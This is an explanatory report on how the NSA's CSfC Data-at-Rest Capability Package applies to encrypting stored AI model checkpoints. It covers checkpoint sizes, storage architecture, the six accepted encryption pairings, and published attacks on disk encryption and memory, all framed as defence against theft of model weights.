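# The CSfC Data-at-Rest Capability Package and the Storage of AI Model Checkpoints

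## What the package is and what a model checkpoint is

The Data-at-Rest Capability Package is the US National Security Agency (NSA) specification for protecting stored classified data with two layers of commercial encryption. It is part of Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), a programme that lets federal bodies protect classified information with commercially available products if they combine and configure them as the NSA prescribes. The current version is 5.1.0, dated 25 March 2026. Many of its rules are written for laptops and the people who carry them.

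A checkpoint is a copy of an AI model saved during training. When an organisation trains a large model, thousands of machines write out these copies. Each can take up many terabytes, and the storage that holds it may stay switched on for years. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, which are the numbers that training has produced, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

### Commercial Solutions for Classified

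The older way to protect classified data is with government off-the-shelf equipment, which the government builds or commissions for its own use. NSA offers CSfC as an alternative, and its policy is to consider CSfC first, though it still supports clients whose needs only government equipment can meet. NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* gives speed as the attraction, because an owner can field a commercial solution (the programme's word for a complete installed system) in months rather than years. Solutions are layered for security because any commercial product may have a flaw, and an attacker who breaks one layer must still break a second.

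A capability package is the design for one kind of solution. NSA's *Capability Packages* web page describes the packages as product-neutral, meaning that each sets out an architecture and its restrictions, and the customer chooses the products. Three of the main packages cover data moving over networks (Mobile Access, Campus WLAN and Multi-Site Connectivity), and the Data-at-Rest package covers storage. A checkpoint sent between two data centres over an untrusted network therefore falls under different rules from the same checkpoint stored on a drive.

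Customers must choose each layer from the Components List, NSA's list of evaluated products. To get a product listed, a vendor builds it to a protection profile, the government's written security requirements for that type of product, and submits it to a commercial laboratory for testing. The vendor then signs an agreement with NSA that requires certification under two federal schemes and commits the vendor to fix vulnerabilities promptly. A storage product with strong encryption therefore qualifies only if its maker has taken it through this process, and makers of large storage systems have not always had a reason to do so.

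### What the package protects, and on what devices

According to the handbook's summary, the Data-at-Rest package uses two independent layers of encryption to protect data up to top secret on a device in a "powered off or unauthenticated state". A device is unauthenticated until someone has presented valid credentials to both layers. How that condition applies to storage that never powers off is a large, separate question.

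According to NSA, the package's designs can keep data confidential and render the device unclassified, but they do not protect the integrity of a device that has left the control of its approved users. For a checkpoint, this means the package guards against a thief who wants to read the weights but gives no assurance against someone who takes a drive, alters it and puts it back. NSA leaves it to the data's owner to decide which data need protection.

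The package calls anything that holds data under the two layers an "end user device". Its definition covers servers, although many readers take the term to mean that the package is only for portable machines. The package also names storage area networks and network attached storage. A storage area network presents remote drives to a server as though they were its own disks, and network attached storage is an appliance that shares files with many computers. NSA's handbook uses a looser phrase for the same equipment, "End User Device (EUD) or DAR protected system", where DAR stands for data at rest. A storage server full of checkpoints is within the package's scope, even where a particular rule is written for a device with a user at a keyboard.

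The package accepts six pairings of encryption layers, some of which involve no file encryption. Full-disk encryption with file encryption on top is one of the six, though it is commonly believed to be the only one.

### From version 1.0 to version 5.1.0

NSA issued version 1.0 of the package in 2014 and had reached version 5.0 by 2020. It reviews its packages twice a year, but a review does not always produce a new version, and 5.0 stayed in force for more than five years. Version 5.0 included a use case for unattended operations, meaning remotely managed systems with nobody present, and optional features that restrict access based on a device's location.

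Version 5.1.0 made five changes that NSA singles out:

- a new pairing in which both layers are software full-disk encryption, which brings the accepted pairings to six;
- guidance on virtual machines;
- a wider set of location-based restrictions;
- guidance for installing CSfC solutions in an environment of high-assurance government equipment;
- more situations in which users should authenticate with several factors, such as a password together with a physical token.

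The all-software pairing and the guidance on virtual machines bring the package closer to how data centres work. The increase in multi-factor authentication is harder to accommodate there, because no one is around to present a token when a storage server restarts at night.

The release came later than September 2025, the date projected in NSA's *Capability Package & Annex Schedule*. The schedule listed planned highlights that included an expanded and clarified unattended use case and further requirements on supply chain risk. Of the planned highlights, the unattended use case is the most relevant to checkpoint storage.

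### Requirements, registration and renewal

Each requirement in the package is a threshold requirement, an objective requirement or both. A threshold requirement is a mandatory minimum. An objective requirement is either a preferred version of a threshold requirement or an optional addition, and an owner can comply with the package without meeting it. When the minimum and the preferred version are the same, NSA marks the requirement "T=O", and it is mandatory.

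Objective requirements matter even to an owner who does not plan to meet them, because NSA sometimes makes them mandatory. In version 2.7.0 of the Mobile Access package, for example, NSA moved twelve requirements on two-factor authentication from objective to T=O. Owners who had not met them then had to make changes. A storage system takes longer to replace than a phone, so its owner has more reason to design for the objective requirements from the start.

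The package also leaves some values for the Authorizing Official to set. This is the senior federal official who formally accepts the risk of operating a system. Among other tasks, the official defines when a device counts as lost, given the mission and the threats around it. The definition takes more thought for one drive among thousands in a machine room than for a laptop, where it is fairly intuitive.

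Before a solution may protect classified data, its owner must register it with NSA. According to NSA's *Solution Registration*, the owner first meets the CSfC programme office, bringing an account of how the system will operate and either network diagrams or a proposed choice of components, and receives a registration number. The owner then submits the full set of documents. A data-at-rest solution needs fewer documents than a network solution; NSA waives the continuity of operations plan, for instance. A reviewer checks how the design meets each requirement. Finally, the Authorizing Official signs a form attesting that the owner will build and configure the solution as described, and NSA replies with a letter that acknowledges the registration for one year. Before switching the system on, the owner must still obtain approval to operate through the organisation's own accreditation process,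 where the letter serves as evidence.

An owner who cannot meet a requirement may request a deviation. Two technical review boards at NSA consider the request and its risks, and the leadership of the agency's Cybersecurity Directorate approves or rejects it. An approved deviation lasts for one registration period, and NSA warns that recurring deviations will receive additional scrutiny and may not be approved again. Deviations are therefore a poor solution to any permanent mismatch between the package and large-scale storage. A parallel file system that cannot satisfy a rule this year will probably not satisfy it next year, so its owner would have to request another deviation every twelve months, with the model's checkpoints already on the drives.

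The Authorizing Official must also ensure that the solution is audited every year for compliance with the current version of the package. The owner renews the registration annually, submitting a new set of documents three months before it expires and registering against the latest version. An owner who does not renew should decommission the solution before the expiry date, and NSA may pass details of expired registrations to enforcement bodies. Owners may register under a new version as soon as it appears, and NSA makes it mandatory within six months. Counted from the date on version 5.1.0, that period ended on 25 September 2026.

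### Who can comply

CSfC exists for national security systems, which US law defines as government systems, including those contractors run for the government, that handle classified information or serve intelligence, military command, weapons and similar functions. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets policy for these systems, issued its Policy 7 in December 2015. The policy applies to every federal department and agency that uses or plans to use CSfC, and it imposes the duty to register. Agencies have a standard test for whether a system qualifies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents* directs staff to a guideline and checklist from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

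A private AI company that holds unclassified weights has no national security system and no Authorizing Official, so it has nothing to register. It cannot truthfully call its storage CSfC-compliant, however closely it follows the design. If the same company runs a classified system for an agency, registration goes through that agency.

The company can copy the design, because NSA publishes the package openly and the products on the Components List are commercial. But each package also has a classified risk assessment, which NSA makes available to government customers on classified networks. Without it, an outside company can't see how much risk NSA believes the rules leave, or which attacks most influenced NSA's choice of rules. The company has to assess the risk itself, and its circumstances may differ from those of an agency with armed guards and cleared staff.

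### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, usually with the data needed to resume training from the same point. A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps, and a program called the optimizer sets the size and direction of each step.

Estimates of a checkpoint's size usually start from 14 bytes per parameter. The working weight, which the hardware uses for most of its calculation, takes 2 bytes. A 2-byte number is too coarse to record small changes. In the common bfloat16 format, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 0.008, so a weight of 1 adjusted by 0.0001 would round back to 1. Training software therefore keeps a more precise 4-byte master copy of each weight and applies the adjustments there. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two more 4-byte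 values per parameter: a running average of recent gradients (the signals that show which way to move the weight) and a running average of their squares.

For a model of one trillion parameters, the sum is as follows.

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weight | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weight | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two optimizer values | 8 | 8 TB |
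| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022, fits this arithmetic closely. BigScience lists 329 GB for the weights and 2.3 TB for the full checkpoint. Those figures come to about 2 and 14 bytes per parameter if the units are binary, with a gigabyte equal to about 1.07 billion bytes.

Checkpoints from more recent training runs can be smaller. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model of 1.04 trillion parameters, almost exactly the size in the table. It reports that the 2-byte weights and a 4-byte store for gradients together occupy about 6 TB of accelerator memory, which agrees with roughly 2 TB for the weights. But the model was trained with a version of the Muon optimizer, which keeps one running value for most parameters where Adam keeps two. If that value takes 4 bytes, a full checkpoint needs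 about 10 bytes per parameter, or a little over 10 TB. DeepSeek achieved a similar reduction for its V3 model by keeping both of Adam's values but storing each in 2 bytes. The 14 TB estimate is therefore sound for conventional training but high for some current methods.

The difference between 14 TB and 2 TB matters for security as well as capacity, because someone who wants to run a stolen model needs only the 2 TB of working weights. The optimizer values are useful mainly for continuing the training run. An owner who removes them before archiving a model cuts the storage bill by a factor of seven, but the archive still holds almost all of the value.

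### How a checkpoint travels

The data start in the memory of the accelerators, the graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips that do the training. Each accelerator holds and saves only a slice of the model, so a checkpoint begins as thousands of pieces. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports pieces of between 1 MB and 4 GB per GPU. Spread evenly over the 16,384 GPUs of Meta's largest run, the 14 TB example would come to about 850 MB each.

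Each accelerator first copies its piece to host memory, the ordinary memory of the server that contains it. Training has to pause during the copy, and this step keeps the pause short. ByteDance's training system, described in *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), cut the pause to several seconds this way. Training then resumes while a background process moves the data onward. On some clusters the data goes next to local flash, the solid-state drives inside the same server. A copy there is quick to write and to reload after a software crash, but it is lost or out of reach if the server itself fails.

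The data then go to shared storage, most often a parallel file system such as Lustre or IBM Storage Scale. Programs can use it like a single large disk with ordinary folders and files, but its software cuts each file into strips and spreads them over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. A single drive therefore holds fragments of many checkpoints and probably no complete one. A separate service records file names and which servers hold which strips. For Llama 3, Meta used its own distributed file system, Tectonic, which had 240 petabytes (240,000 TB) of storage on 7,500 servers and could sustain 2 TB per second. Under the package's broad definition of an end user device, each of those servers could count as one.

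Checkpoints worth keeping may move on to an object store, a service that keeps each piece of data as an object with a unique key. Programs put, fetch or delete objects through web-style requests. Amazon S3 is the best-known example, and many organisations run compatible systems on their own hardware. To change even a few bytes of an object, a program generally has to replace the whole object. Object stores therefore suit data that nobody will change, and they usually cost less per terabyte than the fast file system. Copies of a checkpoint may exist in several of these places at once, and an owner who wants to protect it has to account for all of them.

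How often a checkpoint is saved depends on how often the machines fail. BigScience saved BLOOM every three hours. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, and each interruption loses the work done since the last save. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that DeepSeek saves about every five minutes. For the 14 TB example, saving every three hours produces 112 TB a day, and saving every five minutes produces about 4,000 TB a day.

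Operators usually keep the latest few full checkpoints for recovery, delete older ones as new ones arrive, and retain a sparser series for evaluation or research. Published counts of retained checkpoints come mostly from open projects with small models. Biderman, Schoelkopf, Anthony and colleagues released 154 checkpoints for each model in *Pythia* (2023), the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. The same number for a model with one trillion parameters would take 308 TB for the weights alone and nearly 2,200 TB with the optimizer data. Checkpoint storage therefore holds two kinds of data with different needs: recovery copies that are replaced on the same drives within minutes or hours, and archived weights that may stay in place for years.

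## What "at rest" means for storage that never powers off

Under the Data-at-Rest package, data is at rest only while the device holding it is powered off, or is on but has not yet received valid credentials. Storage for a training run is almost never in either state.

Federal security rules also use a looser meaning. Under *SC-28 Protection of Information at Rest*, a control in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue for federal systems, information is at rest when it is on a system component and is neither being processed nor in transit. Even on a busy file server, a checkpoint meets that definition as soon as the write finishes, whereas under the package it is not at rest until the server is off. An owner can therefore meet SC-28 with storage that NSA would regard as open and classified.

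### How a device opens and closes

The data on an encrypted drive stays encrypted even while people are using it. The difference between a locked and an unlocked drive is whether the system has the keys in working memory. The Full Disk Encryption international Technical Community's *collaborative Protection Profile for Full Drive Encryption* (2026) divides the work between two components. One collects a password, token or other credential and derives a value from it. The other, the encryption engine, uses that value to unlock the data encryption key, which encrypts the stored data. The engine needs this key for every read and write, so the key stays in memory until the device closes.

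The package calls unencrypted classified data red, data with one layer of encryption gray, and data with two layers black. When a program reads a checkpoint, the outer layer turns black data into gray, and the inner layer turns gray into red. The copy on the drive stays black. A device's state under the package depends on which of these conversions the device can currently perform.

| State | What has happened | Data within reach |
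|---|---|---|
| Powered off | The device has no power and holds no usable keys in memory | Black |
| On but unauthenticated | The device has started, but neither layer has received a valid credential | Black |
| Outer layer open | Someone has authenticated to the outer layer only | Gray |
| Both layers open | Someone has authenticated to both layers | Red |
| Locked | Someone opened the device and then locked it, and keys may still be in memory | Red, if the keys remain |

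Once someone unlocks a device, it stays classified until it is powered off. Locking the screen is not enough, because that blocks the keyboard but may leave the encryption keys in memory. The same reasoning applies to a storage server when an administrator logs out or disconnects a file system. Only powering the server off returns it to a state in which its data counts as protected under the package.

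A storage server passes through the first few states each time it starts and then stays fully open. If it restarts once a month and takes ten minutes to come back, it is closed about 0.02 percent of the time.

The product tests allow slightly more latitude than the package does. The Full Disk Encryption international Technical Community lets a vendor choose which power-saving states count as safe, from a list that includes sleep with the memory still powered. The product must destroy all its plaintext keys when it enters any state the vendor has chosen. Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, has an equivalent standard for file encryption, the *PP-Module for File Encryption*, which also includes requirements for data in power-managed states. Storage servers rarely sleep, so these provisions matter mainly in an emergency. A disk-encryption vendor may let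 a remote management system trigger the safe state, so an operator who discovers an intruder could lock an array remotely. Training would stop and could not resume until somebody authenticated again.

### Drives in network storage

NSA applies the rule directly to large storage in section 5.5 of the package. The package protects drives in a storage area network or network attached storage only when the system is off. A storage array is therefore within the package's scope, but the package does not protect it while it is running.

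An array is useful only if it decrypts. Once both layers are open, it answers requests from other machines by reading black data and sending out red or gray data, depending on where the inner layer runs. That data is then in transit, and NSA directs owners to separate packages for live use. Section 5.5 names Mobile Access and Campus WLAN, which cover remote devices and wireless networks. Neither obviously fits the cabling between a parallel file system and its training servers. An owner connecting two fixed data centres would more naturally look to Multi-Site Connectivity, whose encrypting gateways NSA describes as part of the network infrastructure.

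Those packages matter where the traffic crosses an untrusted network. If the storage and the training servers share one room that the government has approved for classified work, the cables may never leave that room, and encrypting the traffic would do little against the remaining threats. An attacker who controls a server at either end of an encrypted link can read the data once it is decrypted.

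### What the package leaves out

NSA excludes three further problems from the package: malicious code on the device, misconfigured operating systems, and keys or plaintext left in memory while the system runs. All three apply continuously to a cluster, but not to a stolen laptop that is powered off.

The tests behind the Components List have the same gap. The Full Disk Encryption Community's stated use case is a device lost or stolen while powered off, before any adversary has had access to it. The Community assumes the machine is free of malware and its owner protects it physically. It does not expect a product to withstand someone who can add malicious code or hardware. Common Criteria's *PP-Module for File Encryption Enterprise Management* gives file encryption the same use case and also leaves out an adversary who obtains a powered device and modifies it.

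The second encryption layer is meant to protect the data if the first has a flaw. But on a running server, both layers decrypt data for an authenticated system by design, so the data can be exposed even if neither layer has a flaw. Adding a third or fourth layer on the same server would not change this.

Misconfiguration deserves more attention on a cluster than on a laptop because there is more to configure. NIST warns in its draft guidance on storage security that changes in storage architecture have made management more complex and configuration errors more likely. On a parallel file system, one access rule that admits the wrong machine can expose every checkpoint, even while the encryption is working normally.

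The exclusion of memory is at least as large. Storage servers keep recently used data in memory to speed up repeated reads. During training, the weights also sit unencrypted in the accelerators and, at each save, in host memory. The 14 TB in a checkpoint is therefore present as red data elsewhere in the building throughout the run, and no rule on stored data covers it.

### Attacks on memory and running drives

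Memory keeps its contents briefly after losing power. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen, Heninger and colleagues filled the memory of several computers with known patterns, cut the power and counted how many bits had changed. At normal operating temperatures, the contents took between a few seconds and about half a minute to disappear. Chips cooled to about −50°C with an upturned can of dust-removing spray typically lost fewer than 1 percent of their bits in ten minutes.

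They then used this in an attack, either restarting a machine into a small program that copied its memory or moving the cold chips to their own computer. Encryption software expands each key into a longer, predictable series of numbers, so they could search the copy for such a series and use its redundancy to correct decayed bits. They used the method to decrypt disks encrypted with BitLocker, FileVault, TrueCrypt and dm-crypt. Dm-crypt is the standard disk encryption in Linux, which most large clusters run.

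Later hardware has made the attack harder but not impossible. Some newer processors scramble data before writing it to memory, but Yitbarek, Aga, Das and colleagues showed in *Cold Boot Attacks Are Still Hot* (2017) that the scrambling on Intel machines was weak enough for them to recover encryption keys. Many current server processors can encrypt memory properly, with a key that stays inside the processor, which should protect the data from a thief who takes only the memory chips.

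An attacker with longer access to a running server can also record the data moving to and from its memory. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues did this with a device they built for under $1,000, which sits between a memory module and the server. The processors they tested always encrypted the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, and the researchers recovered signing keys from the repetitions. They needed physical access and special preparation of the machine, so the threat comes more from an insider or a hostile data centre than from a burglar.

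Self-encrypting drives avoid part of the problem, because their data encryption key stays in the drive's controller and never enters the server's memory. But once unlocked, a drive stays unlocked as long as it has power. Müller, Latzo and Freiling exploited this in *Self-Encrypting Disks Pose Self-Decrypting Risks* (2012). They kept a running drive powered, moved its data cable to a second computer and read the contents there, which worked because the drive could not detect that it was connected to a different machine.

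These experiments mostly used desktop and laptop computers, so their exact timings should not be applied to a modern storage server. But they show that a sudden loss of power clears memory less reliably than an orderly shutdown. The Full Disk Encryption international Technical Community recognises this and requires vendors to explain in their guidance which conditions leave keys in memory and how long users should wait after an unexpected power loss before treating the memory as erased. Users are supposed to stay with the equipment until then, which they cannot do if it is stolen.

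### Five ways to steal a checkpoint

If the 14 TB checkpoint from the one-trillion-parameter example is spread evenly over 1,000 drives, with no spare copies, each drive holds 14 GB of it, including 2 GB of the working weights. In this scenario, the drives encrypt themselves, which provides the outer layer, and software on the storage servers provides the inner layer. No drive stores the credentials that open it. The system has been running for months, so both layers are open.

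If someone pulls a drive from the running array, two layers still protect the data. Pulling the drive cuts its power, so its controller loses the key and will require a credential when it next starts. The inner key was in the server's memory, which the thief does not have. This is close to the main threat that disk-encryption products must resist, in which an attacker connects a stolen drive to his own computer and reads the raw sectors. He would have to find a 256-bit key. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying half the possible keys would take about 2 × 10⁵¹ years.

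The count falls to one if the thief keeps the drive powered while moving it, as Müller and colleagues did. It also falls to one if the owner never set a credential on the drive, because many self-encrypting drives encrypt data by default but unlock for anyone until someone configures them.

NSA's statement on network storage refers to the system being off, but the array is still on when the drive is removed. The cryptography protects the drive either way, but the owner should get the Authorizing Official's agreement before treating the drive as unclassified.

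A thief has to disconnect a whole rack to move it, and the servers lose their keys when the power goes. Once the memory has faded, two layers protect the data. However, some racks carry batteries that keep the servers running for a few minutes, and a prepared thief could use that time or cool the memory to preserve the keys for longer. The danger is greater if a chip or key server inside the rack supplies the credentials automatically at startup, because the thief can then unlock both layers by plugging the rack in again. Central key servers should therefore be somewhere else and should refuse requests from a rack that has moved. A rack may hold hundreds of drives, so a mistake could expose much of the checkpoint in one theft.

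Two layers of encryption protect a **retired drive**, and whoever acquires it gets no live memory to attack. But they can keep the drive for years, while its old keys may still be in use on the cluster. If the inner key covers a whole volume and later leaks, only the outer layer still protects the drive. Destroying the drive's own data encryption key before the drive leaves prevents a later key leak from defeating the outer layer too. All this assumes that the owner turned on encryption before writing any weights to the drive, because sectors the drive has marked as bad can retain older, unencrypted data.

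None of the encryption layers protects the data from an intruder with a valid storage account. When he requests the checkpoint, the servers decrypt it as they would for any user with permission to read it. File permissions and monitoring may still stop him. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, he could copy the 2 TB of working weights in about 27 minutes and the full checkpoint in a little over three hours.

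A different inner layer could improve this result. Common Criteria requires file-encryption products to prevent anyone, and any other software on the machine, from accessing information without the proper credential. If the training servers encrypt the files before sending them to storage, and the keys are separate from the storage accounts, the intruder gets only gray data, which is still protected by one layer of encryption. That layer doesn't help if the intruder has taken over the account that runs the training job, because the job needs to read its own checkpoints.

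**An attacker who reads a server's memory** can take the inner key and any plaintext there, which no layer protects. If he controls the server, he can also read the drives through it, because they are unlocked, so no layers remain. If he has only a copy of the memory and later obtains a drive that has lost power, the drive's own encryption still protects the data, which leaves one layer. If the owner had used the new pairing, in which both layers are software, the copied memory would have contained both keys and the drive would have no layers left. This is one practical advantage of keeping the two keys in separate hardware.

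### How much protection is left for an always-on cluster

Critics of using the package on a live cluster can argue that it protects against a theft few capable attackers would attempt. The two layers count only while a device is off or unauthenticated, but a cluster's storage is on and authenticated nearly all the time. The people most likely to steal model weights, on this argument, will reach them while the storage is on.

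The first premise is secure, since it is NSA's own position and the product standards rest on the same one.

The second is true of a cluster as a whole but not of its drives, which are removed one at a time while the rest keep running. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 drives, of which 1.5 percent fail each year, and its owner replaces the rest on a five-year cycle. About 150 failed drives and 2,000 ageing ones then leave the building every year. Each loses power as soon as it comes out of its slot. Data-at-rest encryption is well suited to protecting these drives, which leave even an always-on cluster every week.

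The size of this benefit depends on what the owner fears. For classified information it is large, because losing even one readable fragment is a serious breach. A thief who wants to run the model gets much less from one drive, because 2 GB of weights out of 2 TB is not enough to run it. He would need most of the drives that hold the same checkpoint. Collecting them is implausible when drives fail one at a time, but quite possible when a contractor removes a thousand old drives together.

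The third premise has good support. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, draws partly on interviews with specialists to identify 38 ways attackers might steal weights, grouped into nine categories. One category is unauthorised physical access. The others include running unauthorised code, using compromised credentials, undermining the access-control system, attacking the supply chain, and recruiting or coercing staff. Most of these routes lead to a running system that will decrypt data on request. The report does not measure how often attackers use each method, so the split between categories cannot show that physical theft is rare. It does show that an owner who had fully implemented the package would still have most of the work of protecting the weights to do. The report recommends, among other measures, keeping all copies of the weights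 on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using hardware that keeps weights encrypted in memory during use.

The argument therefore shows that the package should not be the main defence for live checkpoints, but it does not justify leaving the drives unencrypted. The controls that stop a network intruder do not protect the data on a discarded drive.

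It also applies much less to archived weights. Recovery copies have to stay online, but a model that finished training last year can be kept on drives that are switched off between uses. An older text of SC-28, carried by STIG Viewer, a website that republishes federal security requirements, states that moving information to off-line storage eliminates the possibility of unauthorised access through a network. An intruder with a storage account could not reach the weights. Switched-off drives are also in the one condition that the package fully covers, with two closed layers and no keys in memory. The drawback is that someone has to power up the drives and authenticate to both layers each time a researcher wants the model.

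## Which two layers are accepted and what makes them independent

Two layers of encryption protect a switched-off drive well only if no single fault can defeat both. NSA therefore restricts which kinds of encryption an owner may combine and has rules on where the two products come from.

### The six pairings

NSA gives each accepted pairing a two-letter designator. The outer layer is the one that a user or system authenticates to first.

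| Pairing | Outer layer | Inner layer | Typical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF | Software full-disk encryption | File encryption | Laptops, desktops and servers with ordinary drives |
| PF | Platform encryption | File encryption | Phones and tablets |
| HF | Hardware full-disk encryption | File encryption | Laptops and servers with self-encrypting drives |
| HS | Hardware full-disk encryption | Software full-disk encryption | Servers and network storage with self-encrypting drives |
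| HH | Hardware full-disk encryption | Hardware full-disk encryption | Equipment with two separate encrypting components |
| S2 | Software full-disk encryption | Software full-disk encryption | Virtual machines |

Software full-disk encryption runs on the host computer and encrypts each sector before sending it to the drive. BitLocker in Windows and dm-crypt in Linux both work this way. In hardware full-disk encryption, the drive's own controller or another dedicated component encrypts the data. Platform encryption is built into a phone's processor and operating system by the phone's maker.

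HS, HH and S2 include no file encryption. HS and HH already appear in NSA's *Data-at-Rest Compliance Checklist* for version 5.0. Manufacturers have used HS for network storage. *Inner vs. Outer Encryption Layers in CSfC DAR*, from the defence electronics company Curtiss-Wright, describes two rugged storage appliances that combine hardware and software disk encryption for use on aircraft and similar platforms. NetApp, which makes much larger storage systems, also has an evaluated pair of layers.

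Disk-only pairings are convenient for a storage server because neither layer has to handle individual files. Their disadvantage is that they unlock everything at once, so a server that has started up can usually read every checkpoint on its drives. With file encryption as the inner layer, an owner can give each model its own key and keep last year's weights locked while this year's training run writes to the same drives.

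The version 5.0 checklist also limits a solution to a single end user device. This suits a laptop, but a cluster's designer might want the training servers to encrypt each file and the drives in a separate storage array to encrypt it again, which would put the two layers on different machines. An owner planning this should ask NSA what counts as the device before buying anything, because the design could need a deviation every year depending on the answer.

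S2 is the pairing closest to ordinary data-centre practice. For example, the physical host encrypts its disk with one product, and a virtual machine on that host encrypts its own virtual disk with another. A thief who takes the drive has to get through both layers, but both keys are in the host's memory while the host is running.

### Why NSA asks for two layers

NSA explains its reasoning in section 4.2 of the package. One layer of encryption, properly implemented and configured, is enough to protect the data. However, products contain flaws and people make mistakes, so an owner cannot be certain that any given layer is working properly. Independent layers will seldom fail together.

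One sound layer is enough for confidentiality, because a thief cannot realistically guess even one 256-bit key. Both layers normally use AES, the US government's standard cipher, so a second layer would not help if AES itself failed. NSA therefore relies completely on AES, and the second layer protects against failures in anything built around it.

Even two sound layers do not stop tampering. Most disk encryption uses XTS, which adds no data for detecting changes. *Self-encrypting deception*, by Meijer and van Gastel, states that someone who alters the encrypted data can turn a chosen 16-byte block of the original into random values. In a checkpoint, 16 bytes hold eight of the working weights. If both layers use XTS on the same blocks, altering the encrypted data still randomizes eight weights. An owner who needs to detect such damage has to keep a separate checksum or signature.

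The claim about flaws and mistakes has plenty of support. NIST studied organisations that build cryptographic products and concluded that correct implementation is difficult. It also noted that earlier research had found many errors, but that research mostly concerned less experienced developers working alone, so it does not show how often established manufacturers fail. The study of self-encrypting drives is more useful here because it examined products from large companies.

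### What researchers found inside self-encrypting drives

Computer scientists Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel examined nine solid-state drives from Crucial, SanDisk and Samsung. They assumed that the attacker has a switched-off drive and does not know the password, which is almost exactly the case the Data-at-Rest package is designed for.

For most models, they obtained the drive's firmware, the software that runs on its controller, either by downloading an update or by copying it from the drive. They then looked for a way to take direct control of the controller. Some drives had a working debugging port on the circuit board. On others, they rewrote a small memory chip that holds part of the startup code. With that access, they could read the code that handled passwords and keys and test whether they had understood it correctly.

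A sound drive uses the password to recover the data encryption key, so the key cannot be recovered without the password. Meijer and van Gastel found that several drives did not do this.

| Drive | Main finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crucial MX100 and MX200 | The password had no cryptographic link to the data encryption key | Compromised |
| Crucial MX300 | An all-zero password could unlock a stored copy of the main key | Compromised |
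| SanDisk X600 | A similar copy was present in most configurations | Probably compromised |
| Samsung 840 EVO and 850 EVO | Safety depended on which password system the owner used and how | Depends |
| Samsung 950 PRO | The design matched the 850 EVO, but owners were likely to use the sound password system | Probably safe |
| Samsung T3 and T5 (portable) | The password had no cryptographic link to the data encryption key | Compromised |

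The Crucial MX100 had the simplest failure. Its firmware computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of the entered password, compared it with a stored value, and unlocked the drive if the two matched. The password played no part in recovering the key. Meijer and van Gastel used the debugging port to make the comparison always succeed, so the drive accepted any password.

Crucial had rewritten the cryptographic code by the time it released the MX300, and that drive did use the password to recover its keys. But the rewrite introduced another fault. The drive had several slots, each of which could hold a password-protected copy of the same main key. When the researchers set up the drive with BitLocker, the firmware filled 18 unused slots with copies protected by an all-zero password. Anyone who could run code on the controller could use one of those slots to unlock the drive.

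Samsung's drives did better when owners used Opal, an industry standard for self-encrypting drives. Meijer and van Gastel found no fault in how the 840 EVO derived its keys under Opal, but in one mode of the older ATA password system, the key again did not depend on the password. To spread wear on flash memory, a solid-state drive also often writes new data to a fresh location and leaves the old copy in place for a while. On the 840 EVO, this meant that setting a password left behind an older, unprotected copy of the key about one time in twenty. The researchers recovered such a copy but judged the attack mostly theoretical, because about a week of office use would overwrite the old key.

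Meijer and van Gastel attribute many of the failures to the standards. The ATA password feature was designed to control access and never required encryption. Opal does require it, but also requires drives to support many passwords and many separately locked areas, and its publisher supplied no reference implementation. Opal's compliance tests check whether a drive responds correctly to commands, which the MX100 would do, since it refuses wrong passwords until someone alters its memory.

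This is a small sample of drives for ordinary PCs and portable use, sold between 2014 and 2018. The three makers sold about 60 percent of solid-state drives in that period, but this does not mean that 60 percent of drives were insecure. The sample is also weak evidence of the failure rate of enterprise drives that have passed a government evaluation. In manufacturers' responses published by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, Seagate said that its enterprise, Opal and federally certified drives had certified mitigations against the threats in the study. This is Seagate's own account, though certification does involve an outside laboratory.

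Later flaws have mostly been in software. In January 2022, the maintainers of cryptsetup, the usual tool for managing dm-crypt on Linux, fixed CVE-2021-4122. This flaw let an attacker with access to a disk alter its header to make it look as if decryption had been interrupted. When the owner next entered the passphrase, cryptsetup resumed the decryption and wrote some of the data back to the disk unencrypted, and the attacker could read it on a second visit.

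BitLocker has had failures at startup. In December 2024, the security researcher Thomas Lambertz demonstrated an attack on Windows computers whose security chip releases the disk key without a PIN. He started the computer with an older Microsoft boot program that still had a valid signature, then collected the key that the program left in memory. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported four more ways to bypass BitLocker, all through the Windows recovery system.

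These attacks bypassed AES without breaking it, by exploiting how passwords, headers and keys were handled. An owner looking at a locked drive would have seen nothing wrong, so NSA's premise that an owner can't be certain of a single layer is well founded. How often a layer fails is unknown, because researchers choose products in which they hope to find flaws.

Meijer and van Gastel reached much the same practical conclusion as NSA. They advised owners who rely on a drive's encryption to add a software product, preferably one with open and audited code, and noted that the two can run together, as they do in the HS pairing. They doubted that hardware encryption adds much, since modern processors encrypt quickly and outsiders can inspect software more easily.

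They also dispute the idea that self-encrypting drives keep secrets out of the server's memory. The host software often keeps the drive's unlocking credential there so that it can reopen the drive after the computer sleeps. A storage server rarely needs to do this, but its owner should check whether it does. If the credential stays in memory with the software layer's key, someone who copies that memory can open both layers of a drive stolen later.

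### NSA's rules on independence

Under requirement DAR-PS-3, the two layers must come from different manufacturers, or from one manufacturer whose products NSA has judged independent of each other. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, the programme originally required two vendors but now accepts one if it can prove that the code and cryptographic implementations of its two products are sufficiently independent.

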